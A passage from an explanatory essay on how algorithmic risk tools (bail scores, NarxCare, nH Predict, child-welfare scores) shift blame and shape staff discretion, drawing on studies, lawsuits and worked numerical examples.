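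So something other than information changed the decisions. Albright thinks it was liability, and told McKay that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". Consistent with this, judges in New York routinely told their courts during the state's bail reforms that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over the low bail set for a man who went on to kill, and critics complained that the amount did not match the man's risk assessment.

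But court records don't show why judges made their decisions. Kentucky's judges may have respected the legislature's wishes, found it a nuisance to give a reason, or drifted towards whatever option the officer presented as normal. Any of these would also have made them more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants without changing how they treated high-risk defendants. Albright did not measure whether voters or newspapers blamed judges less for mistakes when they had followed the advice. The study is strong evidence that a recommendation itself affects decisions, but weaker evidence that blame is the reason.

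After Obermeyer and colleagues published their study of the care programme, the manufacturer offered a common defence of such tools, saying its recommendation was "just one of many data elements" for selecting patients. Albright casts doubt on this defence by replying that Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, and the recommendation still changed what they did.

### When no advice is better than good advice

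McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, asked how to design a tool whose users are reluctant to go against its advice. They used a principal–agent model, in which one party (the principal) tries to influence the decisions of another (the agent) who knows things the principal doesn't. Here the principal designs the tool, and the agent is a judge who sees its recommendation and also learns things in the courtroom that the tool has no record of. The two agree on how bad each mistake is, but the judge suffers an extra penalty, Δ, for a mistake made against the tool's advice. When the tool recommends detention, the judge's cut-off therefore falls from *D* ÷ (*D* + *H*) to *D* ÷ (*D* + *H* + Δ). Albright's model instead gives the judge a discount for mistakes that follow the advice. In the table above, the "detain" row is an example of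 the penalty, with Δ = 9, and the "release" row is an example of the discount.

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest two reasons why the penalty might exist. One is institutional. A doctor facing a malpractice claim has to show that the treatment did not depart from accepted practice, and a manager can more easily explain a bad hire if the assessment was favourable. The other is psychological. People tend to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain, and they judge both against a reference point. If the recommended action becomes that reference point, a mistake made by departing from it hurts more, even if nobody else hears about it. Both explanations predict the same decisions, but changing the liability rules would help only with the institutional one.

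The penalty makes judges follow a recommendation even when they know it is wrong in a particular case, so a sound recommendation can be worse than none. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 100 defendants because 12% of people like them commit serious misconduct, which is above the 10% cut-off. In court, the judge learns that 50 of them pose a risk of only 6% and the other 50 a risk of 18%. Suppose too that a serious offence actually does 9 units of harm to the public and a needless detention does 1.

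A judge with no recommendation releases the 50 safer defendants. Three of them commit offences, which counts as 27 units of harm. Of the 50 who stay in jail, 41 would not have offended, which adds 41 units and brings the total to 68. If a "detain" recommendation doubles the blame for a bad release, the judge's cut-off drops to about 5% and all 100 go to jail. Detaining 88 of them is needless, so the total harm is 88. The tool's prediction was correct, and so was its advice for the group as a whole, but the recommendation led the judge to ignore what the hearing had revealed.

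McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that if people are afraid to go against one kind of advice, the tool should generally give that advice less often, and that it should be able to give no recommendation when it is unsure. They prove that if there is no penalty for mistakes made when the tool gives no recommendation, there is always a way to use this option that does at least as well as the judge alone or the tool alone. Even where the tool produces a numerical score, which judges may read as advice, hiding the middling scores can do more good than harm. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, also distinguish between what an algorithm should do if it made the decisions itself and what it should recommend to a person who may not comply.

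These results assume idealised judges who understand exactly what a recommendation means. Real judges might read too much into the absence of one. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that a missing score could itself be a warning if people come to think that the tool withholds it for especially risky cases. Kentucky's law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so a judge who released one was not going against its advice, although the "high" label may have been enough to discourage release.

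### Judges before an election

If blame matters to judges, they should pay more attention to it when their jobs are at stake. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail decisions around competitive partisan elections. It covers 38,953 hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019, and 17 of the judges were up for re-election in 2017. The algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases, but judges released 67% of those defendants.

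Just before the election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow "detain" recommendations. Soon afterwards their decisions returned to normal. The number of defendants who committed offences or missed court before trial changed little, so the extra detentions seem to have improved safety very little.

An election raises *H* in the formula. But a higher *H* would make a judge stricter even without an algorithm. *Rules Versus Norms* (Dippel and Poyker, 2021) found that elected judges in some states pass longer sentences when they are up for re-election, and that the pattern varies with how often sitting judges face a challenger. The bail judges may have become tougher on defendants where the recommendation would protect them from blame, or simply on the defendants who looked most dangerous, and these would mostly be the same people.

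Angelova and colleagues asked whether public scrutiny leads judges to use algorithms better, and the result is discouraging under either reading. This does not mean that the judges' usual overrides were wise, and *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) gives reasons to doubt that they were.

### The opioid score

NarxCare, the opioid risk score that Hoffmann classed as a failure of oversight, analyses state databases of controlled-drug prescriptions for patterns such as a patient using several doctors or pharmacies. It does not include an order to refuse a prescription. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* (Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that 52 of the 54 US prescription monitoring programmes have adopted NarxCare.

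Police in some states can see the data, so if a doctor prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient who then overdoses, investigators can look up the warning the doctor ignored. A doctor who refuses may leave a patient in pain, but the patient bears most of that harm. Suppose the doctor feels only half the harm of a needless refusal, so that *D* is 0.5, and expects to suffer a harm of 18 if a patient overdoses after a high score. The cut-off is then 0.5 ÷ 18.5, or just under 3%, so the doctor would refuse a patient who had a 97% chance of taking the drug safely.

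Pharmacists have similar reasons to be cautious. In opioid litigation in 2021, a senior pharmacy director testified about a concern that pharmacists would make "knee-jerk" decisions from the score alone. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Prescribing in Opioid Use Disorder Care* warns that reducing a patient's history to one number can lead a clinician to react to a label instead of reviewing the data. Neither source measures how many patients lost their medication as a result of such decisions.

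It is also unclear how much of the harm comes from bad scores. The vendor keeps the formula secret, and independent tests are scarce. A study the vendor sponsored in 2016 found that the score predicted accidental overdose deaths, but it used only cases from Ohio. Another study found only fair agreement between a prescription-database score and a World Health Organization screening questionnaire. NarxCare is therefore not a proven case of an accurate model causing harm. Better scores would spare some patients, but doctors would still have a reason to refuse anyone whose score might look bad to an investigator.

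Kabella and colleagues argue that the tool also shifted blame on a much larger scale, from the companies that made and distributed opioids to the people who prescribed and took them. They examined 48 internal documents, most of which became public through legal settlements. In 2014 the national association of pharmacy boards and an industry group linked to the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt released a video that taught pharmacists to spot a "doctor shopper". In 2017 Virginia's governor announced a $3.1 million grant from Purdue Pharma, another opioid manufacturer, to connect NarxCare to medical records. These documents are good evidence that manufacturers promoted and paid for such tools, but it is harder to establish whether the public blamed the companies less as a result.

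### Who ends up with the blame

Automation can also shift blame onto a person who had little control over the system that failed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

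Driver-assistance software is an example, though in this case the software itself also failed. Hoffmann describes a US road safety investigation that found many crashes in which the system passed control to the driver less than a second before impact. No driver can do much in that time, yet a report that recorded only who had control at impact would name the driver.

Kentucky's judges were in a better position because the legislature had publicly endorsed the recommendation. But the companies behind NarxCare and nH Predict present the tools' outputs as guidance only. These disclaimers preserve the frontline worker's discretion on paper but also leave that worker responsible for the result. A low score may then give a doctor little protection if the patient overdoses, while a high score is still damaging evidence against a doctor who prescribed.

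### When cover is useful

Sharing the blame can improve decisions if the person making them is too cautious. Suppose a serious offence by a released defendant does the public four times as much harm as a needless detention, but a judge who fears bad publicity acts as if it did nine times as much. The judge should detain defendants whose risk of a serious offence is above 1 ÷ 5 = 0.20, but instead uses a cut-off of 0.10. A "release" recommendation that halves the blame moves the judge's cut-off to 0.18, which is nearly right. But if an offence does do nine times as much harm, the original cut-off was correct, and the same recommendation leads to releases that do more harm than good. McLaughlin and Spiess also note that their argument against strong recommendations depends on the designer and the judge agreeing about how harmful each mistake is. When they disagree, a strong recommendation may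 help.

Kentucky's legislators evidently thought judges were too strict. They recommended leniency for everyone with fewer than 14 points, although a cutoff of 4 points would have roughly matched the existing rate of lenient decisions. Albright's study measures what judges decided, not what defendants did next, so it cannot show whether the legislators were right.

Doctors can also benefit from protection against blame. The CDC (2022), the US public health agency, cites a survey of Maryland physicians, most of whom felt that prescription databases had made them more comfortable prescribing opioids and had reduced the amounts prescribed. A reassuring record may make it easier to treat a patient's pain. The survey covered the databases, not NarxCare's score.

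An organisation can also remove recommendations that protect its staff from blame. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain people in immigration proceedings. Hausman explains in *Risk Assessment as Policy* that the tool could recommend release, detention or referral to a supervisor until 5 June 2017, when the agency removed the release recommendations. Release rates fell by half. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so, as Albright points out, nobody can say how much of the fall came from removing the recommendations. But an officer who still wanted to release someone no longer had a recommendation to point to if the release went wrong.

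## How workloads, targets and override rules limit staff judgement

Staff who are willing to take the blame for overriding a recommendation may still have no practical way to override it. The organisation decides how many cases each person handles, how it measures their work and how much paperwork an override requires. Any of these can prevent staff from acting on their disagreement with the output, even when they have the formal authority to do so.

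### NaviHealth's one per cent target

nH Predict, the program that gave Frances Walter 16.6 days, works from answers that a case manager types in. Ross and Herman describe a session about a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. The case manager entered his diagnoses and answered questions such as how much trouble he had eating with a spoon and whether he could read a newspaper. Within minutes the program projected a stay of 17 days. Its reports also estimate how much function a patient will regain, how much therapy they need and how likely they are to go back to hospital.

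Several former employees told Ross and Herman that they found these reports useful but objected to how managers used them after Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, bought NaviHealth in May 2020. According to internal documents, case managers in 2022 had to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the program projected. For 2023 the company cut the margin to less than 1%. The margin applied to the total for a whole caseload, so if the program projected 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be less than 101 days.

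Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist who worked as a case manager, says NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing her performance goals, including this one, and for filing documents late, which she blames on her patient load. Other former staff said managers challenged people who kept asking for longer stays and questioned whether they needed retraining. According to a training document, when a nurse thought a patient was not safe to leave, case managers were to point out that the projection came from similar patients around the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?"

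UnitedHealth says NaviHealth neither uses the tool to deny care nor rewards staff for doing so. It says the 1% target is based on company-wide data and is one of several performance measures, and that managers do not apply it to individual patients. The company therefore disputes the target's purpose, but not its existence. The evidence that staff were disciplined is weaker because it comes mainly from a few former employees, most of them anonymous.

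### Missing the target with a correct projection

Suppose the program is exactly right on average. Half of all patients need 6 days and half need 14, nobody can tell in advance which are which, and the program projects 10 days for everyone. A case manager with five patients of each kind uses 100 days and meets the target. Another happens to have six patients who need 14 days and four who need 6, and would use 108 days. The 6-day patients have already gone home, so the only way to save days is to shorten the stays of people who still need care. Sending one of them home a week early would bring the total to exactly 101.

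How often this happens depends on the number of patients. The table gives the chance that a case manager misses the target when every patient stays exactly as long as they need.

| Patients counted | Misses a 3% target | Misses a 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 38% |
| 50 | 34% | 44% |
| 10,000 | Almost never | Less than 1% |

Ross and Herman found the target in a document that set out one case manager's goals, and a presentation tracked a group of case managers against it each month. With a few dozen patients, the result would mostly reflect who happened to be ill that month. UnitedHealth's reply would be a good one if the company had used the figure only to monitor its total business, where quick and slow recoveries cancel out.

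The 2023 document also counted "short stays", including those cut short by a return to hospital. In the example, a slowly recovering patient who goes back to hospital on day 3 and does not resume the stay uses 11 fewer days than expected. The case manager with 108 days would then have 97, well within the target, even though that patient fared worst.

A better model would narrow the spread around each projection, so a manager would miss the target less often. It could not remove the spread, because some patients catch pneumonia or fall after the program has made its estimate. Ziad Obermeyer, one of the researchers who studied the care programme, told Ross and Herman that the average stay in the database also partly reflects what earlier patients could afford and whether they had family at home.

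### Who may say yes

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the company's account. Care coordinators, who are nurses or therapists, may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that a patient qualifies, they pass the case to a medical director, a physician who decides using Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or one director for every 16 coordinators.

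Coordinators can only say yes, which on paper favours the patient. But according to the same filing, they use the program to help set each patient's review dates. The projection can therefore affect when a case comes up for a possible denial, even if the physician never looks at the projection. Former staff told Ross and Herman that the company had them time their reviews so that patients could leave on the projected date. In Walter's case, which involved a different insurer, the medical director did cite the projection.

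The physician's review also depends on how carefully the physician reads what staff have written. In 2021 staff complained that one physician kept ending coverage for patients whom they had marked as not ready to leave, including some who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing" and told them to keep documenting their cases. NaviHealth says it trains its physicians to read every document, and a senior manager said the company had not known of the complaints.

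Until November 2023, internal rules also barred the coordinators from approving rehabilitation for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, and for several other groups, such as people with certain wounds. They had to send these requests to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians usually refused. NaviHealth disputes this, though it also says it does not know its denial rates. It says complicated cases needed a physician's expertise. That would be a sensible reason for a second opinion, but it is a less convincing reason to stop a nurse approving rehabilitation for a resident with a newly broken hip when the same nurse could approve it for someone with the same injury who lived in a flat. The company later decided that nurses and therapists could handle more of these cases.

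### What the Lokken lawsuit has settled

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his nursing home that July, and his family paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later, according to *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says* (Payerchin, 2023). His estate and another family sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and more plaintiffs have since joined.

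In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two remain, for breach of contract and for breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims. The court must decide whether the company broke that promise by using nH Predict.

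No court has yet decided whether the program makes coverage decisions, and the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) expressly leaves the question open. The order requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the program's design and purpose, but not its source code. The company must also produce records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on care after a hospital stay. These records could confirm or undermine the former employees' account of the 1% target.

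The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The company took on NaviHealth's staff and procedures along with its software, so the increase cannot be attributed to the projections alone.

The best-known number in the case, a "90% error rate", is an allegation. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces it to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Very few patients appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases, so the figure does not measure how often the program is wrong. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, is less careful about the 1% target. He attributes the threat of discipline to the internal documents, but it came from former employees.

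The case is moving slowly. The plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone whose benefits UnitedHealth denied because of nH Predict, and the case should be ready for trial in about December 2027 under the timetable in Elkins (2026), *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs, who say they overpaid for their insurance, replied in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the request came more than a year after the deadline. One plaintiff, William Hull, has died since the suit began, and in July his lawyers asked the court to let the executors of his estate replace him.

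A court could rule for UnitedHealth because a physician made every denial, as the contract promised, without deciding whether the target led coordinators to refer patients too early.

### A second for each claim

A physician's approval is a weak safeguard if the physician has no time to read the file. Cigna, another large insurer, is being sued over a system called PxDx, which checks whether the procedure on a bill matches a diagnosis for which Cigna will pay. Potter reports that, according to the complaint, the system let doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. ProPublica, which revealed the practice in 2023, put the average at 1.2 seconds per claim. At that rate, a doctor could sign 3,000 denials an hour but could not have opened any patient's file.

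Cigna says that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments, and that it cannot deny anyone care because the review comes after the treatment. This timing limits the harm, although a patient may still get the bill. The software may have matched the codes perfectly, but the codes don't show why a doctor ordered an unusual test, which a physician's review is meant to find out.

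Less extreme time pressure can also change decisions. The NaviHealth case manager who ran the program for the man with the broken shoulder had 27 patients, and during one recent week had 40. With 40 patients, a 40-hour week leaves an hour for each, in which to gather records, attend meetings and speak to the family. The case manager told Ross and Herman that it was "impossible" to process everything correctly. Accepting the program's projection takes no extra time, but the case manager has to use part of that hour to make a case for a longer stay.

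Experiments suggest people respond to such pressure in different ways. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people solved logic puzzles with several kinds of AI help. Time pressure changed how they used the help, and those who tended to accept wrong advice used it differently from the others. The participants had no caseload or manager, so the study is only a rough guide to what happens in an insurer's office.

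Language models add another kind of work, because staff now check text that they would once have written. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025), 20 primary care doctors worked through a simulated inbox of patients' messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The simulation was small and did not test whether a lighter workload would have helped, but it does show that a doctor's name on a reply is poor evidence that the doctor caught its errors.

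A summary may be harder to check than a draft reply. A doctor who knows the patient can recognise a false statement in a draft, but a caseworker has to read the original file to notice that a summary has left something out. If the organisation has set the caseload assuming that nobody will read the files, the caseworker can do this for only a few people.

### A written reason for saying no

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which cases officials should take up. The campaign group Privacy International used freedom of information requests to obtain documents which reportedly show that officials must write an explanation if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. The Home Office describes the tool as a set of rules for prioritising work and says that a person remains responsible for every decision.

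Even a small amount of paperwork can lead an official to accept a recommendation they think is probably wrong. Suppose an official thinks there is a chance *q* that a recommendation is wrong. Accepting a wrong recommendation and rejecting a right one each do 10 units of harm. Rejections must be explained in writing, and the official treats that effort as equivalent to 2 units of harm. The official therefore rejects the recommendation only if 10*q* is greater than 10 × (1 − *q*) + 2, which means when *q* is above 60%. Without the paperwork the cut-off would be 50%, so an official who thinks a recommendation is 55% likely to be wrong would reject it without the paperwork but accepts it with the paperwork. A heavier workload raises the cut-off further, because writing an explanation is a greater burden when the next case is already waiting.

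Requiring an explanation discourages officials from departing from a sound rule out of prejudice or habit, and it gives a reviewer something to check. Kentucky's judges often departed from the advice on bail despite a similar requirement, but they had to write only a couple of words, and nobody knows how many more would have departed without the requirement.

If officials must give reasons only when they reject the system's recommendation, a manager can examine every disagreement but cannot tell whether the officials who agreed had read the file. Asking for a brief reason for acceptances as well as rejections would bring the cut-off in the example back to 50%, but it would slow down every case. To save time, the organisation could ask for reasons for every rejection and a random sample of acceptances.

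### Saving an override for a worse case

Staff may also have only a limited number of overrides. A caseworker who gives one family a better placement than the rules suggest uses up a place, and a supervisor may allow only so many overrides a month. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a worker who sees *T* cases one after another and can override the default in at most *K* of them. The worker can see how much each person would gain from an override. The best policy is to use an override only when this gain is at least as large as the expected benefit of saving it for a later case.

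Suppose a staff member handles two cases in turn and can override the default in only one. In each case, an override has a ½ chance of gaining nothing, because the default is already right, a ¼ chance of gaining 8, and a ¼ chance of gaining 32. Keeping the override for the second case is then worth (½ × 0) + (¼ × 8) + (¼ × 32) = 10 on average, so using it on the first is better only if it would gain more than 10.

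| Gain in the first case | Chance | Value of keeping the override | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | Keep it |
| 8 | 25% | 10 | Keep it |
| 32 | 25% | 10 | Use it |

A person who would gain 8 is left with the default, even though the worker knows it is the wrong decision for them. Half the time, the second case then does not need an override, and the worker finishes with one unused. A supervisor who looked only at the totals would see the unused override and might conclude that the limit had done no harm.

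The worker is right to be careful, given the limit, because this policy produces an average total gain of 15.5 over the two cases, compared with 15 for using the override at the first opportunity. With no limit, the average would be 20. Most of the loss therefore comes from the limit, and the worker cannot recover it through better judgement.

Pokharel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the size of the gains does not affect how often a worker should override. If every gain in the example were ten times larger, the threshold would also be ten times larger and the choices would be the same. The inequality between the gains does affect how often the worker should override. If the two possible gains were 18 and 22 instead of 8 and 32, the threshold would still be 10, and the worker should use the override on either. Workers who occasionally meet an emergency have more reason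 to save their overrides, so people with moderate problems are less likely to get one.

NaviHealth's target is similar to such a budget, with about one spare day for every 100 the program allotted. A case manager who expects a very ill patient next week has a reason not to use the spare day on someone who needs only a little more time.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with real decisions using records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which offers more stability but is scarcer. They sometimes put a household in a shelter when its circumstances would normally have led to transitional housing. They were less likely to do this when more households had left transitional housing in the previous week, and the odds fell by 19% for a typical increase of about four departures. Caseworkers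 also seemed more willing to move households up from shelter to transitional housing, but that result was weaker and could be due to chance.

Departures from the usual placement were more common on Mondays than later in the week, and more common in October, when the federal budget year begins, than in December. The model predicts this early use of departures when the gains are fairly equal. But households that had waited all weekend may have had more unusual needs by Monday, and the researchers say their data cannot separate the two explanations.

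The St. Louis caseworkers relied on their own judgement and had no algorithm to override. The researchers worked out a "default" afterwards by training a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household, so some apparent overrides may be ordinary decisions that the tree failed to predict. The records also do not include a fixed limit on overrides or what each household would have gained from a different placement. The link with vacancies fits the model, but as Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge, it also fits the simpler explanation that caseworkers use more discretion when they have more places to offer. A stronger test would need an agency that caps overrides at a known number and follows up the people its staff left with the default.

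## What staff judgement adds and how it is lost

A limit on overrides does harm only if the decisions it prevents would have been better than the tool's recommendations. Many would not have been, since decades of research have found that statistical models tend to predict better than experts. An organisation that limits how often its staff override a good model may therefore be protecting people from the staff's mistakes and prejudices.

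Overriding an accurate tool usually makes decisions less accurate. Suppose a tool's yes-or-no recommendations are right in 80 cases out of 100, and a caseworker reverses 20 of them at random. On average, 16 of those 20 were right, so the caseworker spoils 16 decisions and corrects 4, leaving 68 right out of 100. Overrides help only if the tool is wrong in more than half of the cases the caseworker reverses, although it is wrong in only a fifth of cases overall. If the tool is right 95% of the time, the caseworker has to find cases where an error is more than ten times as likely as usual.

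### Bail judges against the algorithm

Court records make it hard to check whether judges can do this. If a judge jails someone the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out how that person would have behaved.

Angelova and colleagues worked around the problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025). They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm recommended detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

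The court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so every judge saw a similar mix of defendants, but some judges were stricter than others. For example, among the defendants whom the algorithm would release at a given cut-off, one judge might have released 80%, of whom 12% were arrested again or missed court, and another 90%, of whom 13% did. Extending that trend to an imaginary judge who releases all of them gives 14%, an estimate of the rate if the court had obeyed the algorithm. The researchers repeated this for a range of cut-offs, which let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, so that a lenient judge did not look like a poor predictor just for releasing more people.

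| Defendants released | Share released | Share of those released who were arrested again or missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Those the judges chose | 83% | 15.9% |
| Those the algorithm recommended releasing | Just over 80% | 13.8% (estimate) |
| Everyone | 100% | 14.7% (estimate) |

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done releasing the same share of defendants. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release by lottery, although the margin of error runs from roughly 41% to 97%. A lottery would give about the same misconduct rate as releasing everyone, but releasing everyone would have led to slightly more incidents in total, about 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

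The extended line is the part of the method most open to doubt. Without the random assignment of cases, the records would be consistent with any share of underperforming judges from 0% to 98%. But when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient real judge, and allowed for the best and worst behaviour from all other defendants, at least 87% of judges still underperformed. The share was 91% when each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society, so the judges do not seem to have been pursuing some other aim, such as preventing the most serious crimes.

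The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, so luck does not explain the differences between them. To see what set the better judges apart, the researchers divided all 62 into a stronger and a weaker group, using a looser standard than the one behind the 10% figure. Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

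The two groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm left out. The weaker judges were harder on people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, facts that predicted little. After a case in which someone already on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges gave more to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford.

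### Child-protection workers who knew more than the score

The older evidence in favour of discretion comes from Allegheny County, whose child-protection hotline began using its risk score in August 2016. The score ran from 1 to 20, and call workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest-risk calls. The county later discovered that a software fault had been feeding wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation. The tool was faulty, but its errors made it possible to check whether the workers could tell when a score was wrong.

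De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that workers saw with the ones they should have seen. When workers saw a score between 11 and 15, they sent an investigator to almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, and to around 30% of the rest. They had good reason to, because investigators went on to offer services to more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the calls that needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss, and 57% of those that the fault had put in that category.

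In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported that the county's workers had also narrowed a racial gap. If the county had investigated every child whom the tool scored as high risk, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of White children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues then re-ran the study using better data from the county and found gaps of 17.9 and 7.1 points (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, 2022). The original study had found the tool more accurate than the workers, but on the new data the workers were slightly more accurate, and the researchers no longer claim that either is better.

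The new figures also make the workers' achievement look smaller. Following the tool alone would have meant investigating 58% of children, whereas the workers investigated 50% of Black children and 43% of White children. So this comparison, unlike the bail study, does not hold the number of investigations fixed. The gap was already 7.8 points before the county had the tool, so the workers prevented the tool from widening it but hardly reduced it.

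A randomised trial in another American county provides stronger evidence. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate a family. In randomly selected cases, the team could see a score for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years, and was free to ignore it. Children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other cases, although the teams did not investigate a larger share of families.

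The teams did not simply pick the highest scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had recently changed and whether a visit would help. The score predicted only how much danger a child was in. They also estimate that the teams did better than the score would have done alone. They calculated this rather than testing it, because the county could not legally let an algorithm decide. The trial's 21% compares workers who had the score with workers who did not.

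### Advisers and admissions officers

In its own trial, Georgia State University randomly assigned 520 students who started in 2016 to specially trained advisers, who met them often and received alerts from Navigate, the drop-out predictor. Another 517 got ordinary advice. Six years later, significantly more of the first group had graduated, but none of the other ten institutions in the wider trial had a significant gain.

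In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) asked whether the advisers had used knowledge that no algorithm had. They compared students who looked alike in the university's records but received different help, such as a referral to careers counselling. If the advisers knew only what was in the records, and their help had no effect, the two groups should have done equally well afterwards. For five of the 20 kinds of help, they did not, and from this the researchers estimate that about two-thirds of what the advisers did was plausibly aimed at the right student using outside knowledge. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, career plans and family circumstances. But the test can only rule out expert judgement, not prove it, because the groups would also have differed if the advisers had chosen students at random and the help had worked.

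Staff judgement can also protect people from an arbitrary choice of model. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, built two equally accurate models for a selective American university. More than 70% of applicants fell in a different tenth of the ranking under one model than under the other. For each of 19,545 applications, the admissions officer saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random. Applicants who happened to get the more favourable score were hardly more likely to get in. This is reassuring if the officers weighed the score against essays and references. But the result would be the same if they ignored the score, and in that case the university gained little from having one.

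### Less effort with a better tool

Allegheny's call workers had learned to judge calls before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired later would catch the same errors. Even experienced staff may stop using their own judgement long before they lose the skill.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes an experiment in which 181 professional recruiters each spent an hour choosing candidates for a job that needed mathematics. A standard test had already measured the candidates' ability. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI tool whose accuracy they knew. The table gives approximate results for the 32 applications that counted.

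| Tool's accuracy | Advice followed | Time per application | Recruiters' correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20 seconds | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker tool spent much longer on each application, and Dell'Acqua concludes that a better tool can make the human and the machine together perform worse. There is good evidence that effort changed, but only weak evidence that decisions got worse. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance. The difference is larger, though still borderline, on a ten-point scale that also accounts for the recruiters' confidence.

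The table offers little support for staff discretion either. Recruiters using the 85% accurate tool were right only 74% of the time, so the employer would have done better to let the tool decide. Recruiters rejected about 15% of the near-perfect tool's advice even though they knew how accurate it was. The experiment took an hour, so it measured attention rather than lasting skill.

### Colonoscopy after AI

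The best-known evidence that a skill can decline comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, counting only examinations they did without AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

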